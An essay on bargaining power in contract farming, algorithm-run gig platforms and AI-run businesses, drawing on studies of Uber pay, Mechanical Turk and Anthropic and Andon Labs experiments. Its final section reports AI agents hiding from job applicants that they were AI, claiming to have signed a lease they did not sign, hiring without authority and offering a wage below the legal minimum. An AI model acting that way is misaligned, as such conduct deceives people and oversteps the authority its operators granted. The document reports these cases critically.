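*Living Under Contract*, a 1994 book about African contract farming edited by Peter Little and Michael Watts, started a tradition of research into who controls the farm as well as how much it earns. Its contributors rejected the idea that the contract is a deal between equals. As Vicol and colleagues recount, Watts and another contributor, Roger Clapp, described contract farming as "disguised proletarianization", meaning that farmers keep their land but become workers in all but name, because the company dictates how they grow the crop. Watts compared such a farmer to "a hired hand on his or her own land".

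Under this arrangement, a company doesn't have to buy land or pay wages, and if a harvest fails, much of the loss falls on the farmer. The farmer's family, including women and children, often does much of the work without pay. Disputes are about prices and production requirements instead of wages and working conditions. Watts also argued that contracts let plantation companies stop sinking money into land while keeping control of the crop. In terms of hold-up theory, the farmer now makes the investment that is hard to recover, and the company is freer to leave.

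None of this requires farmers to become poorer. According to Minot and Sawyer, the book itself concluded that incomes had risen for a moderate to high proportion of the farmers in the schemes it covered. Its concern was with problems that accompanied the higher incomes, such as conflict within families over who did the work and who got the money, and growing inequality between households.

The strongest part of the book's case is that contract farmers take orders and also bear the losses, and a higher average income doesn't answer it. Farmers may be happy to follow instructions that improve their harvest, but if they follow the company's instructions and lose the crop, they may get nothing and still owe money for the fertiliser. The millions of people who are glad to take orders from an employer in return for a wage don't face this risk, because they still get paid at the end of the month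 after following a bad instruction.

The evidence in this tradition consists largely of case studies, which Vicol and colleagues acknowledge cover less ground than the economists' surveys and are hard to compare or generalise from. Researchers interested in conflict may also choose to study schemes that have a lot of it.

Later research is more mixed. In north-eastern Laos, traders who bought maize under contract helped to provide roads and credit, and they and the farmers depended on each other fairly equally until yields and prices fell. In Java, researchers found some contract farmers who did fit the description of disguised workers. Farmers also fight back, as in the Philippines, where indebted oil palm growers sold fruit to other buyers and deliberately stopped repaying their loans. Vicol and colleagues reject the view that contract farmers are passive victims, but they say that schemes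 that put both sides under this much strain regularly collapse.

### How to measure income and power separately

Suppose a household earns 1,000 a year selling maize and vegetables to several traders, then signs a contract and earns 1,400. Over the next five years, the traders stop coming to the village because most of its farmers now sell to the company, and the household runs up a debt. If it left now, it would earn only 600. A survey would correctly record a gain of 40 percent. But the company had to offer more than 1,000 to get the household to sign, and it could now cut the household's income to just over 600 before leaving became the better choice.

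The studies that Ton and colleagues reviewed would not have detected this. The reviewers set out to cover farmers' market power as well as their income, but found no study that had estimated how contracts affected market power. To find out, researchers would have to measure income and power separately.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Household income | Yearly income from all sources after costs and loan payments, for everyone who signed up, including those who left |
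| Pay for the family's work | The same income divided by the hours that family members worked |
| Outside option | What other buyers in reach would pay, and what the household could earn from other crops or jobs |
| Cost of leaving | Debt due at once, penalties, and the value of trees or buildings that the farmer would lose |
| Influence over terms | How often farmers have got a price, grade or instruction changed, and what happened to those who complained |
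| Share of the losses | Who pays when the harvest fails or the market price drops |

Researchers would need to collect these figures before farmers sign and again several years later, since a household's alternatives may disappear slowly. They could also ask farmers how large a pay cut would make them leave. The household in the example would have said about 400 in the first year and about 800 five years later, although its income hadn't changed.

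## Do people who earn through algorithm-run platforms lose bargaining power?

A ride-hailing driver supplies the car, fuel and insurance, then waits for trip offers on a phone. Software chooses which driver gets each offer and sets the pay. Passengers rate the driver afterwards, and the company can close the driver's account. Researchers call this algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price, rate and end people's work. Couriers, freelancers, cleaners and beauticians now find work in similar ways. These platforms are in the middle grade of AI-run intermediary, because software sets pay and access under rules a company has written. They have existed long enough for researchers to study the people who depend on them.

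### The comparison with chicken growers

Some critics of large companies call this kind of work "chickenization". In her 2020 book *Break 'Em Up*, the law professor Zephyr Teachout compared chicken growers with people who depend on technology platforms. The writer Cory Doctorow applies the term to Uber drivers, Amazon's delivery contractors and people who make online videos, in Pluralistic's *Revenge of the Chickenized Reverse-Centaurs*. He argues that growers are independent only in name, because the company tells them how to work and then sets their pay without negotiating.

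| | Chicken grower | Ride-hailing driver | Online freelancer | Online seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who buys the equipment | Grower, usually with a loan of 10 to 15 years | Driver buys or rents a car | Freelancer needs little more than a computer | Seller buys the stock |
| Who sets the pay | Company, partly by ranking growers afterwards | Platform, before the driver accepts | Client and freelancer, less the platform's commission | Seller sets the price, platform sets the fees |
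| Who judges the work | Company | Passengers and the platform's software | Client | Customers |
| Who can end the relationship | Either side, but the grower still owes the bank | Either side | Either side | Either side |
| What a person loses by leaving | Most of the value of the houses, perhaps the farm | Rating and bonuses, but not the car | Rating and contact with clients | Reviews, but not the stock |

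Doctorow's comparison overstates how weak the growers' position is. He writes that each chicken farmer has only one buyer, but about three-quarters of growers in the 2006 USDA survey reported at least two companies in their area. He also writes that companies pay growers just enough to cover their costs and debts, which is hard to reconcile with the above-average incomes of growers' households.

The closest match to a grower is probably an Amazon delivery contractor, a small firm that employs drivers to deliver Amazon's parcels and makes a much larger commitment than an Uber driver does. According to Doctorow, these firms have to buy Amazon vans and use Amazon's maintenance, and Amazon can drop them without notice, leaving them with leases and wages to pay.

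Uber also shows drivers what a trip pays before they accept it, whereas growers have to wait for the tournament results to learn their pay. But drivers have only about 15 seconds to judge an offer, often while driving, according to Pluralistic's *Workplace "flexibility" isn't*. They don't see what the passenger is paying, and Uber doesn't pay them for time spent waiting for the next offer.

### Buyer power over people who have invested little

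Expensive equipment is not the only source of a buyer's power, so even people who work from a laptop and can easily change clients may lose bargaining power. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, clients post small tasks, such as labelling a picture, and workers choose which to do for a few cents each. A worker who dislikes one client's pay can pick another client's task within seconds.

In 2020 the economists Arindrajit Dube, Jeff Jacobs, Suresh Naidu and Siddharth Suri published estimates of how strongly workers on the site respond to pay, using a large collection of posted tasks and data from five earlier experiments. Both sources gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that a client who cuts pay by 10 percent loses only about 1 percent of the work.

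In the standard theory of monopsony, a buyer facing an elasticity of *e* maximises its profit by paying this share of what the last unit of work is worth to it:

Share paid = e / (1 + e)

With an elasticity of 0.1, workers' share of what their work is worth is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), which pools estimates from many labour markets, suggests that firms could pay about 12 percent less than the work is worth, leaving workers about 88 percent.

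The 9 percent figure is what a client could get away with paying in theory. Dube and colleagues didn't observe clients paying so little for work of known value, and many clients may pay more because they want to be fair or haven't tried paying less. Workers may also respond little to one task's price because comparing hundreds of tasks takes longer than doing one. But the result does show that being able to leave freely doesn't guarantee workers a competitive price.

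### How individual pay works

On Mechanical Turk, a client normally offers everyone the same price for a task, but ride-hailing companies can vary the price for each trip and potentially for each driver. In 2023 the law professor Veena Dubal called this "algorithmic wage discrimination", meaning that companies use changing formulas and data about each worker to pay people different hourly rates for broadly similar work. She also called it "gamblification", because drivers can't predict how much they will earn in a day.

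The tomato cannery turned down the eleventh tonne because it would have had to raise the price for every farmer. If it knew what each farmer could earn from beans, it could pay a little more for that tonne and pay the same as before or less for the rest. It would buy more tomatoes, but each farmer would earn barely more than they would from beans. Setting pay individually can therefore create more work while leaving workers almost none of the gains.

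To do this, a company has to know how little each person will accept. A driver who takes badly paid trips may reveal that they need the money. Uber's chief executive told investors in 2024 that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on patterns in drivers' behaviour. This could mean sending airport trips to drivers who like them, or paying less to drivers who rarely refuse trips. Outsiders need pay records to tell which of these is happening.

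### What happened to Uber drivers' pay?

The most detailed records come from Britain, where the law lets people request the data that a company holds about them. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses data that 258 Uber drivers obtained this way with help from the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

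Uber originally based British fares on time and distance and kept a fixed percentage, at first 20 and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, which let the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. In the following year, drivers' average pay for each hour logged in to the app fell from £22.20 to £19.06 after inflation. Average pay for each hour spent on a trip or on the way to a passenger fell from £37.01 to £35.91. Neither measure deducts the cost of the car.

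The first drop is about 14 percent and the second about 3 percent, so most of the loss seems to have come from longer waits between trips. Drivers told the researchers that Uber had recruited many new drivers. That could have lengthened the waits under any pricing system. But Uber doesn't pay drivers for waiting, just as a chicken company doesn't make the loan payments on a grower's empty house, so it has less reason to avoid recruiting too many drivers.

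Uber's average share of fares stayed at 25 percent, but its median share rose to 29 percent. It took a larger share of many fares than before and a smaller share of others, and on some trips it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. It tended to take the largest shares of the most expensive fares. Before its other costs, Uber kept £11.70 per hour of a driver's trip time, up 38 percent from £8.47. The £8.47 figure covers 2020 to early 2022, when the pandemic disrupted travel, so it may not reflect normal times.

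Binns and colleagues also tested whether pay had become unpredictable by training statistical models on more than 60 features of each trip, such as its length and the time of day. A model trained on 2022 trips predicted 2023 pay very poorly, which suggests that drivers' knowledge of which trips paid well lost much of its value. However, a model trained on 2023 trips explained 89 percent of the variation in 2024 pay, so drivers could perhaps relearn the system if Uber did not change it. This result also suggests that pay still depended mostly on the trip, though it does not rule out smaller adjustments aimed at particular drivers.

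There are some signs of hold-up, which should produce worse terms for established workers than for newcomers. Of the 114 British drivers with records for the years before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour afterwards, while drivers who joined later earned more than the established ones. An interviewee in *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) says gig workers in India often complain that new recruits get more orders and better pay. But platforms also pay bonuses to attract new people, which may explain some of the difference. The British drivers whose hourly earnings fell had similar lengths of experience to those whose earnings rose, which is evidence against a simple penalty for long service.

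The British drivers had volunteered their data to a campaign group, so they may have had more problems than most drivers. Binns and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of dynamic pricing from the effects of changes in demand or the number of drivers. The study is good evidence that many drivers' pay got worse, but weaker evidence that the algorithm caused it.

### Who gets the fare in the United States?

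Len Sherman of Columbia Business School studied the trip histories of three Uber drivers in Florida and Texas, covering 50,000 rides over about a decade. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers 2026) reports that the drivers kept 80 to 85 cents of each dollar passengers paid in the early years and about 60 cents after pay cuts in 2019. Sherman estimates that by 2026 Uber's average share of the fare had passed half in many American cities.

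Uber disputes this and reports an average share of 21 percent for the third quarter of 2025, according to Feedbagel's *Uber's take rate exceeds 50% in some cities, driver study finds*. Part of the disagreement is about whether Uber's share should include insurance and other costs. Suppose a passenger pays $40, the driver gets $19, and Uber attributes $13 to those costs. Uber's share is 52.5 percent with them and 20 percent without them.

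Sherman therefore examined the costs themselves by comparing 100 nearly identical trips that one driver made on the same 60-mile route. Uber's reported insurance and operating costs ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, time and type of service didn't explain the differences, but the reported costs were higher when the passenger paid more and when the driver received less. Real insurance costs shouldn't depend on how much money is left after paying the driver. This is a good reason to doubt the lower figure, though one driver's trips aren't enough to establish how Uber calculates costs everywhere.

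A larger sample might show a different trend. *FairFare* (2025) describes a project that collects American drivers' records. Among those drivers, platforms' share peaked at about 44 percent around 2021 and 2022, fell to about 24 percent in early 2024 and then rose again. An earlier study by Sherman found that Uber's share rose from 32 percent to 42 percent between 2022 and late 2024, according to Newser. The drivers in both samples chose to share their data, so neither sample is a reliable guide to the national trend.

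Drivers in the *FairFare* project guessed that platforms took 55 percent of fares, when the actual figure was 33 percent. They still had reason to complain, since they thought 21 percent would be fair. Farmers who can't check a company's scales can also overestimate how much they are losing.

### What happened when Lyft showed drivers the split?

In February 2024 Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, promised drivers at least 70 percent of what passengers paid each week, after third-party fees. It also began showing them how it split each fare. Lyft introduced the policy in some cities three months before the rest of the country. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies* (Li, Liu and Sundararajan, 2026) uses that gap to compare drivers in and around Los Angeles, with data on about 47 million rides.

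For their most cautious estimate, they followed 1,335 regular drivers and compared how the drivers' work changed that February with how it had changed a year earlier. The policy increased the drivers' hours by 8.6 percent and their hourly earnings by about 18 percent. Other methods gave much larger effects, but they compared drivers who had started working in the Los Angeles market with drivers who hadn't yet, and drivers may enter a new market in weeks when they already plan to work more.

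Drivers who had received more than 70 percent every week before the change also worked more afterwards. The guarantee gave them little, so they were probably responding to the new information. Similarly, farmers in the Vietnamese dairy experiment invested more once they could check the company's results.

Lyft also earned more from each hour of a driver's work, which is evidence that squeezing workers doesn't always benefit a platform. But Lyft competes for drivers with a larger rival and can benefit from being the company they trust, so its success doesn't show whether a platform with no serious competitor would make the same offer. Lyft supplied the data but didn't pay the researchers.

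### Rejected tasks and closed accounts

A farmer can at least try to sell rejected peppers to another buyer, but a microtask worker can't resell picture labels that a client rejects, because nobody else wants labels for those pictures. The client also receives the work before deciding whether to pay for it.

In surveys by the International Labour Organization (ILO), 86 percent of microtask workers and 34 percent of freelancers said clients had rejected their work, and many thought the rejections were unjustified. *Resilience through resistance* (Williams and Rani, 2026) brings these results together with surveys of drivers and couriers from 2017 to 2023.

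The 86 percent is the share of workers who had experienced a rejection, not the share of tasks that clients rejected. If clients rejected one task in a hundred at random, about 87 percent of workers who had done 200 tasks would have had at least one rejection. The surveys therefore show that rejection is common among workers, but not how much income they lose or how often clients are wrong to reject work. Finding out would require independent reviewers to check a sample of rejected work, as a laboratory can check rejected milk.

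Drivers and couriers face a harsher penalty called deactivation, in which the platform closes or suspends their account. In the ILO surveys, 19 percent of taxi drivers and 15 percent of delivery workers said this had happened to them. Interviewers found many respondents at taxi stands, petrol stations and restaurants, where they were unlikely to meet anyone who had lost an account for good and left the trade. Because of this survivor bias, the true figures may well be higher.

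*Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (Walk-Morris, 2026) cites city data showing that ride-hailing platforms in Chicago reinstated fewer than 4 percent of the more than 30,000 drivers they had removed. The low figure could mean that appeals are unfair, that few drivers appeal, or that most of the removals were justified. A higher rate wouldn't necessarily be better, because platforms have to remove dangerous drivers.

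Individual cases show how errors might happen. Gregory Hardin, a driver with high ratings, told Walk-Morris that Uber flagged his account after he logged in from a new phone and deactivated it two weeks after he bought the phone. Uber may have had other reasons, but a driver who can't see the evidence has trouble answering it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists deactivation claims by an Uber driver and a Lyft driver, both of whom lost and neither of whom got access to the evidence. New York City has passed a law limiting deactivations, and Uber and Lyft are challenging it in court, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

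### Ratings that stay on the platform

Freelancers may own no specialised equipment, but many have spent years building a good rating. If they can't take that rating to another platform, it is a relationship-specific investment, like a contract farmer's chicken house.

Suppose a freelancer with excellent ratings earns 30 an hour and works 20 hours a week. If she moved to a rival platform, she would have to accept 18 an hour for the first 26 weeks to attract clients, and would then earn 30 again. Moving would cost her 12 × 20 × 26 = 6,240. If she expects to work for another two years, or 2,080 hours, her current platform could take up to 3 more an hour before moving became worthwhile. A newcomer without ratings would not face this loss by choosing the rival.

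Freelancers could avoid this problem by keeping their clients when they leave, but 69 percent of those in an ILO survey said their platform restricted working with clients outside it. Platforms have a legitimate reason for such rules, since clients and freelancers could otherwise meet on the site and then avoid the commission. The rules also make the freelancer's investment harder to take elsewhere.

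Customers can damage a worker's rating, but not a farmer's chicken house. Williams and Rani report that some taxi passengers give low ratings to avoid paying for a trip. *Understanding, Challenging, and Demystifying Perceptions of Gig Worker Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that African-American workers tend to receive lower ratings, which can affect their access to work and pay. Workers can therefore lose part of their investment in a rating without the platform changing its terms.

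Online sellers are in a similar position, because a shop with thousands of good reviews on one marketplace has to start without them on another. But sellers own their stock and usually set their own prices, so they resemble crop farmers with marketing contracts more than chicken growers. eBay and Etsy say they keep 10 to 15 percent of each sale, according to The Rideshare Guy.

Even a modest fee can give a marketplace considerable power over a seller's income. Suppose a shop sells goods for 100,000 a year, pays 12 percent in fees and has 20,000 left after all its costs. If the fee rises to 17 percent, the owner loses a quarter of that income. The owner may still stay if moving would cost more than 5,000 a year in lost sales. A seller whose loyal customers order directly has much less to fear, which is a good reason to sell in more than one place before depending on any of them.

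### Is it easier to leave a platform than a chicken farm?

Leaving is much easier for most drivers than for chicken farmers, who may lose a family farm if they quit. A car costs far less than a chicken farm, and its owner can use it on another app, drive it to a different job or sell it. Drivers still pay for fuel, insurance and wear (Fortune, 2026), and some take on car loans they wouldn't otherwise need. They can also lose the car in a crash. More than a third of the platform workers who answered a Human Rights Watch (2025) survey had been in at least one work-related car accident.

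Many workers also use several platforms at once. Preliminary results from the Lyft study suggest that drivers who also worked for competitors responded more strongly to the new terms. Such drivers can move their hours to a competitor within a day if a platform treats them badly, whereas a chicken grower may need years to find another company and refit the chicken houses.

Low entry costs protect drivers from hold-up, but they also make drivers easy to replace. If anyone with a car can sign up, newcomers quickly fill the gap when an experienced driver leaves, and pay can stay low even though nobody is locked in. Driverless cars may make this worse. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports data from the firm Gridwise showing that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since the robotaxi company Waymo arrived. Other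 changes in the city could have contributed. If passengers are leaving both Uber and Lyft, switching from one to the other won't help a driver much.

Most people who work through these platforms don't depend on them for a living, at least according to the companies. Lyft says 96 percent of its drivers also have other work or are students, and DoorDash says 90 percent of its couriers spend less than 10 hours a week on deliveries. The Mercatus Center quotes both figures. Someone with another wage can turn the app off when the pay is bad.

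These figures count people rather than hours. If 90 couriers work 5 hours a week and 10 work 45 hours, 90 percent of them are part-timers, but the 10 full-timers do half the work. The worry about dependence mainly concerns these full-timers. Phenomenal World cites an estimate, based on a broad definition of gig work, that about 10 percent of American workers, or 17 million people, rely on it as their main source of income.

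Some people accept lower pay because they can choose their hours. A parent who is free only while the children are at school may prefer irregular work at £15 an hour to a fixed shift at £18. Low pay alone therefore doesn't prove that a driver has lost bargaining power.

David Weil, who examined Uber's and Lyft's internal data as an expert witness for Massachusetts, agrees that people like to control their hours. But in *The Dangerous Myth of Flexibility* (2026), he argues that the companies use this preference to justify denying workers basic protections. He thinks they could offer the same flexibility and still pay at least the minimum wage for time spent waiting. The companies would then have to limit how many drivers could log in at quiet times, so some drivers would have less freedom to choose when to work. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much they earn at those times and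 what else they could be doing.

### How workers resist

Platform workers have a version of side-selling. A beautician who finds a customer through an app may offer to come back next month for cash, which avoids the commission and the rating system. Williams and Rani found many such tactics. Delivery workers in China use several phones to collect several bonuses, and some freelancers in poorer countries disguise their location to get better-paid tasks.

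Drivers also share information in online groups, which helps them compare pay and work out how the software assigns jobs. In the ILO surveys, around 28 percent of app-based taxi drivers and 33 percent of delivery workers belonged to such a group. Chicken growers would find it harder than drivers to hide what they do, because the company owns the birds and visits the farm.

Few individual workers join public protests, although researchers counted more than 1,900 protests in 57 countries between 2017 and 2022. In the ILO surveys, about 9 percent of taxi drivers and 3 percent of delivery workers had joined a group action such as a demonstration or a mass log-off. About two-thirds of those who took part said they hadn't yet achieved their aims. Participation among taxi drivers ranged from a third in Morocco to 0.5 percent in Mexico, so the technology alone can't explain why people don't organise.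 In the United States, new laws have given hundreds of thousands of drivers the right to bargain collectively, according to *The tip of the spear*, a thesis on the campaigns behind them.

One of the clearest successes came in India in 2021, when women who provided beauty services through Urban Company protested against blocked accounts and rising commissions. An early meeting with the company achieved nothing. After the workers held sit-ins and blocked roads, the company accepted 12 of their 13 demands, including a cap on commissions and the right to cancel some jobs without a penalty.

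But the company also retaliated against workers who had taken part. Some received legal notices, and managers joined WhatsApp groups to find out who was organising. Others received no jobs even though their accounts still appeared active, which researchers call shadow blocking. This is harder to recognise than a company no longer sending chicks to a chicken grower, because a beautician with an empty schedule may not know whether the company is punishing her or the week is just quiet.

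## What changes when AI makes the intermediary's decisions?

When Urban Company's beauticians protested, people at the company decided which demands to accept and whom to punish. An AI agent running such a platform could make those decisions. Hardly anyone yet earns a living through an AI-run business, so the evidence on what AI would change comes from a few small shops, some experimental markets and economic theory.

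### What have AI agents decided so far?

*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave the AI agent Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna hired the staff after interviews of 5 to 15 minutes and made offers to about half the applicants, according to RetailWire. Luna told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked, because it expected the news to put off good candidates.

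Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full operational authority over a café in Stockholm (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, 2026). Mona advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers without human help. It was less good at running the kitchen, and ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kilos of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, 2026).

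Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a similar experiment in the AI company's own offices. An agent called Claudius found suppliers and set prices for snacks, drinks and novelties. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Another employee had to point out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

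| Business | What the AI decided | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Shop in San Francisco | Stock, prices, opening hours, staff rules, whom to hire | Signed the lease, employed the staff, prompted and carried out the dismissal |
| Café in Stockholm | What to order, whom to interview and hire | Signed the lease, prepared the food, pointed out ordering mistakes |
| Anthropic's office shops | Suppliers, prices, discounts | Approved purchases, stocked the fridges, stopped unlawful deals |

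No one could safely depend on any of these businesses for income. Luna's shop had made no profit by August 2026, and a reporter who visited in September found no customers, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except advertising Andon Labs. Claudius did better, and its loss-making weeks became rare.

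In September 2026 Andon Labs launched Pion, a platform that lets other people try this. A person sets the strategy, and AI agents with access to email, phones and bank accounts do the rest. The businesses on Pion were still losing money, according to *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

Of the people in these cases, the artists who supply Luna's shop most resemble contract farmers. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice from the shop's first two weeks, mentions consignment deals with local artists. On consignment, a shop usually pays the artist only after it sells the work, so the artist bears the loss if it doesn't sell. The post may be unreliable, since Luna also claimed to have signed the lease, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. In any case, the artists can sell elsewhere, as can Luna's other suppliers.

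### Estimating the least a person will accept

An intermediary with years of records may be able to estimate the lowest pay each person would accept. Suppose a delivery company with no competitor has 40 couriers, and a day of each courier's work is worth 120 to it. Ten couriers would accept a minimum of between 60 and 70 a day, ten between 70 and 80, and so on up to 100, depending on what other work they can find.

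If the company can't tell the couriers apart, its most profitable offer is 90. Thirty couriers accept, and the company makes 900 a day. With an AI that can tell which group each courier belongs to, the company can offer each group just enough for everyone in it to accept.

| Least the courier would accept | Pay with one offer for everyone | Pay with the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 70 | 90 | 70 |
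| 70 to 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 80 to 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 90 to 100 | No work | 100 |

The company's profit rises to 1,400. Ten more people get work, but the 20 couriers with the worst alternatives take a pay cut. The estimate doesn't have to be very precise to have this effect.

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about prices for consumers. Better information about what each customer wants can make a market more efficient, but it doesn't determine who gets the benefit. They add that a customer's AI agent might hold back information to get a better price. A courier's agent could likewise hide that the courier urgently needs money, though it would be hard to hide which jobs the courier had accepted before. A competing company that offered everyone 90 would protect the couriers more reliably.

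### Cheaper monitoring and grading

Chicken companies rank growers against each other partly because they can't watch hundreds of farms. With cameras, sensors and AI to interpret the data, a company might be able to see how well each grower looks after the birds. It could then pay for good care directly, and growers would no longer lose money because a neighbour had a better flock. But the company could also issue far more orders. Moneywise reports that Luna, which has access to the shop's security cameras, changed the staff handbook after seeing a worker on a smartphone during a quiet period.

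Accurate grading would help many farmers. The Ethiopian traders who judge wheat by its colour can't pay more for grain that yields more flour, and a cheap, accurate AI test would let them do so. The test could also settle disputes if farmers can use it too.

Suppose an independent test costs a farmer 30, and the buyer has to pay in full if the test proves the farmer right. A dishonest buyer can underpay by 29 on each load, because the test would cost the farmer more than it recovered. If AI cuts the cost of the test to 2, the buyer can underpay by only 1. But if only the buyer has the new technology, the test still costs the farmer 30. The buyer then knows exactly what the crop is worth and can go on underpaying by 29.

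### Rules that change quickly

Koch Foods allegedly kept exit penalties in its contracts for years, which gave growers time to discuss them and investigators time to collect evidence. An AI intermediary could change its rules every week and set different rules for each person. By the time a courier understood a rule and found others who objected to it, the company might have replaced that rule.

Software could help the couriers by saving each version of their terms, identifying changes and comparing terms between couriers. This would make unfair treatment easier to prove, but it would do less for someone who can't afford to refuse the new terms. A grower with a 15-year loan, for example, needs terms that last, because the loan payments are still due even if software warns the grower immediately that the terms have become worse.

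AI managers can also be erratic in enforcing rules. Luna's handbook called for a written warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Because Luna forgot the rule, a worker kept arriving late for weeks. This suited the worker for a while, but staff can't plan around a rule that may suddenly be enforced again.

### No human buyer to persuade

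Replacing a buyer's staff with AI would remove the protection that Williamson saw in their personal integrity, unless the AI acted with the same integrity. So far, AI managers have mostly been more lenient than human ones. Luna, the AI manager, spent months giving warnings and arranging extra training for the worker who kept arriving late. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

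The AI agent Claudius gave away so much that Anthropic put a second agent in charge of it. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the second agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that training the underlying models to be helpful led the agents to act like a friend who wants to be nice.

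A supplier would be unwise to rely on an agent's generosity. Anthropic later reduced Claudius's ill-judged discounts by giving it better instructions, and any company that loses money this way has a reason to do the same. A generous agent also doesn't necessarily treat people fairly. Claudius favoured whoever was talking to it, accepted one employee's unsupported claim about how colleagues had voted, and offered the security guard an illegal wage.

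People may still be able to shame the AI's owners. The baristas in Stockholm put Mona's strangest orders on a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers could see them. Andon Labs itself wrote about the shelf, and the company could change Mona's instructions if it was embarrassed. Such public pressure works only if the owners care about their reputation and can correct the AI.

### One model making decisions for many buyers

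Suppose five vegetable buyers each wrongly reject 10 percent of good loads. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only one good load in 100,000. If they all use the same AI model and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all five will reject one good load in ten. Five buyers would then give the farmer no better chance of selling a good load than one would. Counting the companies in an area, as the USDA's survey of chicken growers did, would therefore overstate how much choice growers have.

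In a small example of this problem, the agent Anthropic put in charge of Claudius, its AI shopkeeper, shared many of Claudius's blind spots. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model. Real buyers would probably add their own data and instructions, so their decisions wouldn't be identical. A shared model also has an advantage, because an inspector who finds a mistake in it can get it corrected for every buyer at once.

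### What could an AI agent do for a seller?

Sellers could use AI too. Shahidi and colleagues build on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that much of the economy is organised around transaction costs, such as finding out prices, negotiating terms and checking that the other side keeps its word. They expect AI agents to do much of this work very cheaply. An agent can negotiate with many parties at once and keep going for months. In their example, an agent starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027.

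An AI agent would help a chicken grower most before the farmer borrowed anything. It could read an integrator's contract, notice a penalty for leaving, and ask every other company in reach for its terms. After the farmer had built the chicken houses, an agent could still look for a rival company with room for another grower, but it couldn't make the houses useful for anything else. Its ability to keep negotiating for a long time wouldn't help much either, because the farmer would still have to make loan payments in the meantime.

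Drivers, freelancers and online sellers could benefit more, since searching for and comparing offers is a larger part of what makes switching hard for them. An agent could compare several apps' offers for each trip, which a driver can hardly do with 15 seconds to decide. A freelancer's agent could apply for work on several sites, but it couldn't transfer the freelancer's ratings between them.

The effects depend heavily on who provides the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which people choose themselves and use on many platforms, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform supplies to its users, as a bowling alley rents out shoes. The platform's agent is convenient and has better data, but it may steer people towards deals that suit the platform and make it harder for them to leave. Platforms might also block outside agents. Users may not notice being steered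 because, as the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy points out, even someone who is happy with a price can't see whether the agent found the best offer or favoured a sponsored one.

Other problems could arise even if every agent served its user faithfully. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. Farmers' agents could similarly flood vegetable buyers with offers. Companies may also respond to better comparison tools by making their prices harder to compare. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely did not.

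Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would be better off overall. Their chapter is mainly about consumers, and they disclose that one of the five authors works for Amazon.

### What happened when AI agents traded?

In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents buy and sell real belongings for 69 of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade, and agents then negotiated without asking their users again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and 46 percent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

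Anthropic ran three more versions of the market, whose deals didn't count. In two of the four versions, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These gaps were about 13 and 12 percent of the average price, which was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

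The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, on a seven-point scale where 4 was the fairest score. The participants were volunteers trading things they could easily have kept, so the experiment can't show what happens to people who need to sell. But if a farmer's cheap agent negotiated with a large company's expensive one, the farmer might lose a similar share of the price on every delivery and still think the deals were fair.

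*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) simulated a larger market. AI agents shopped for 100 invented customers among 300 invented businesses, which also had AI agents. Each customer wanted particular dishes or services at the lowest price. The strongest models came close to the best possible result when the researchers showed them only the three best-matching businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves.

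With 100 search results instead of 3, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4, though the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. These results count against the idea that AI will help people by comparing everything on offer.

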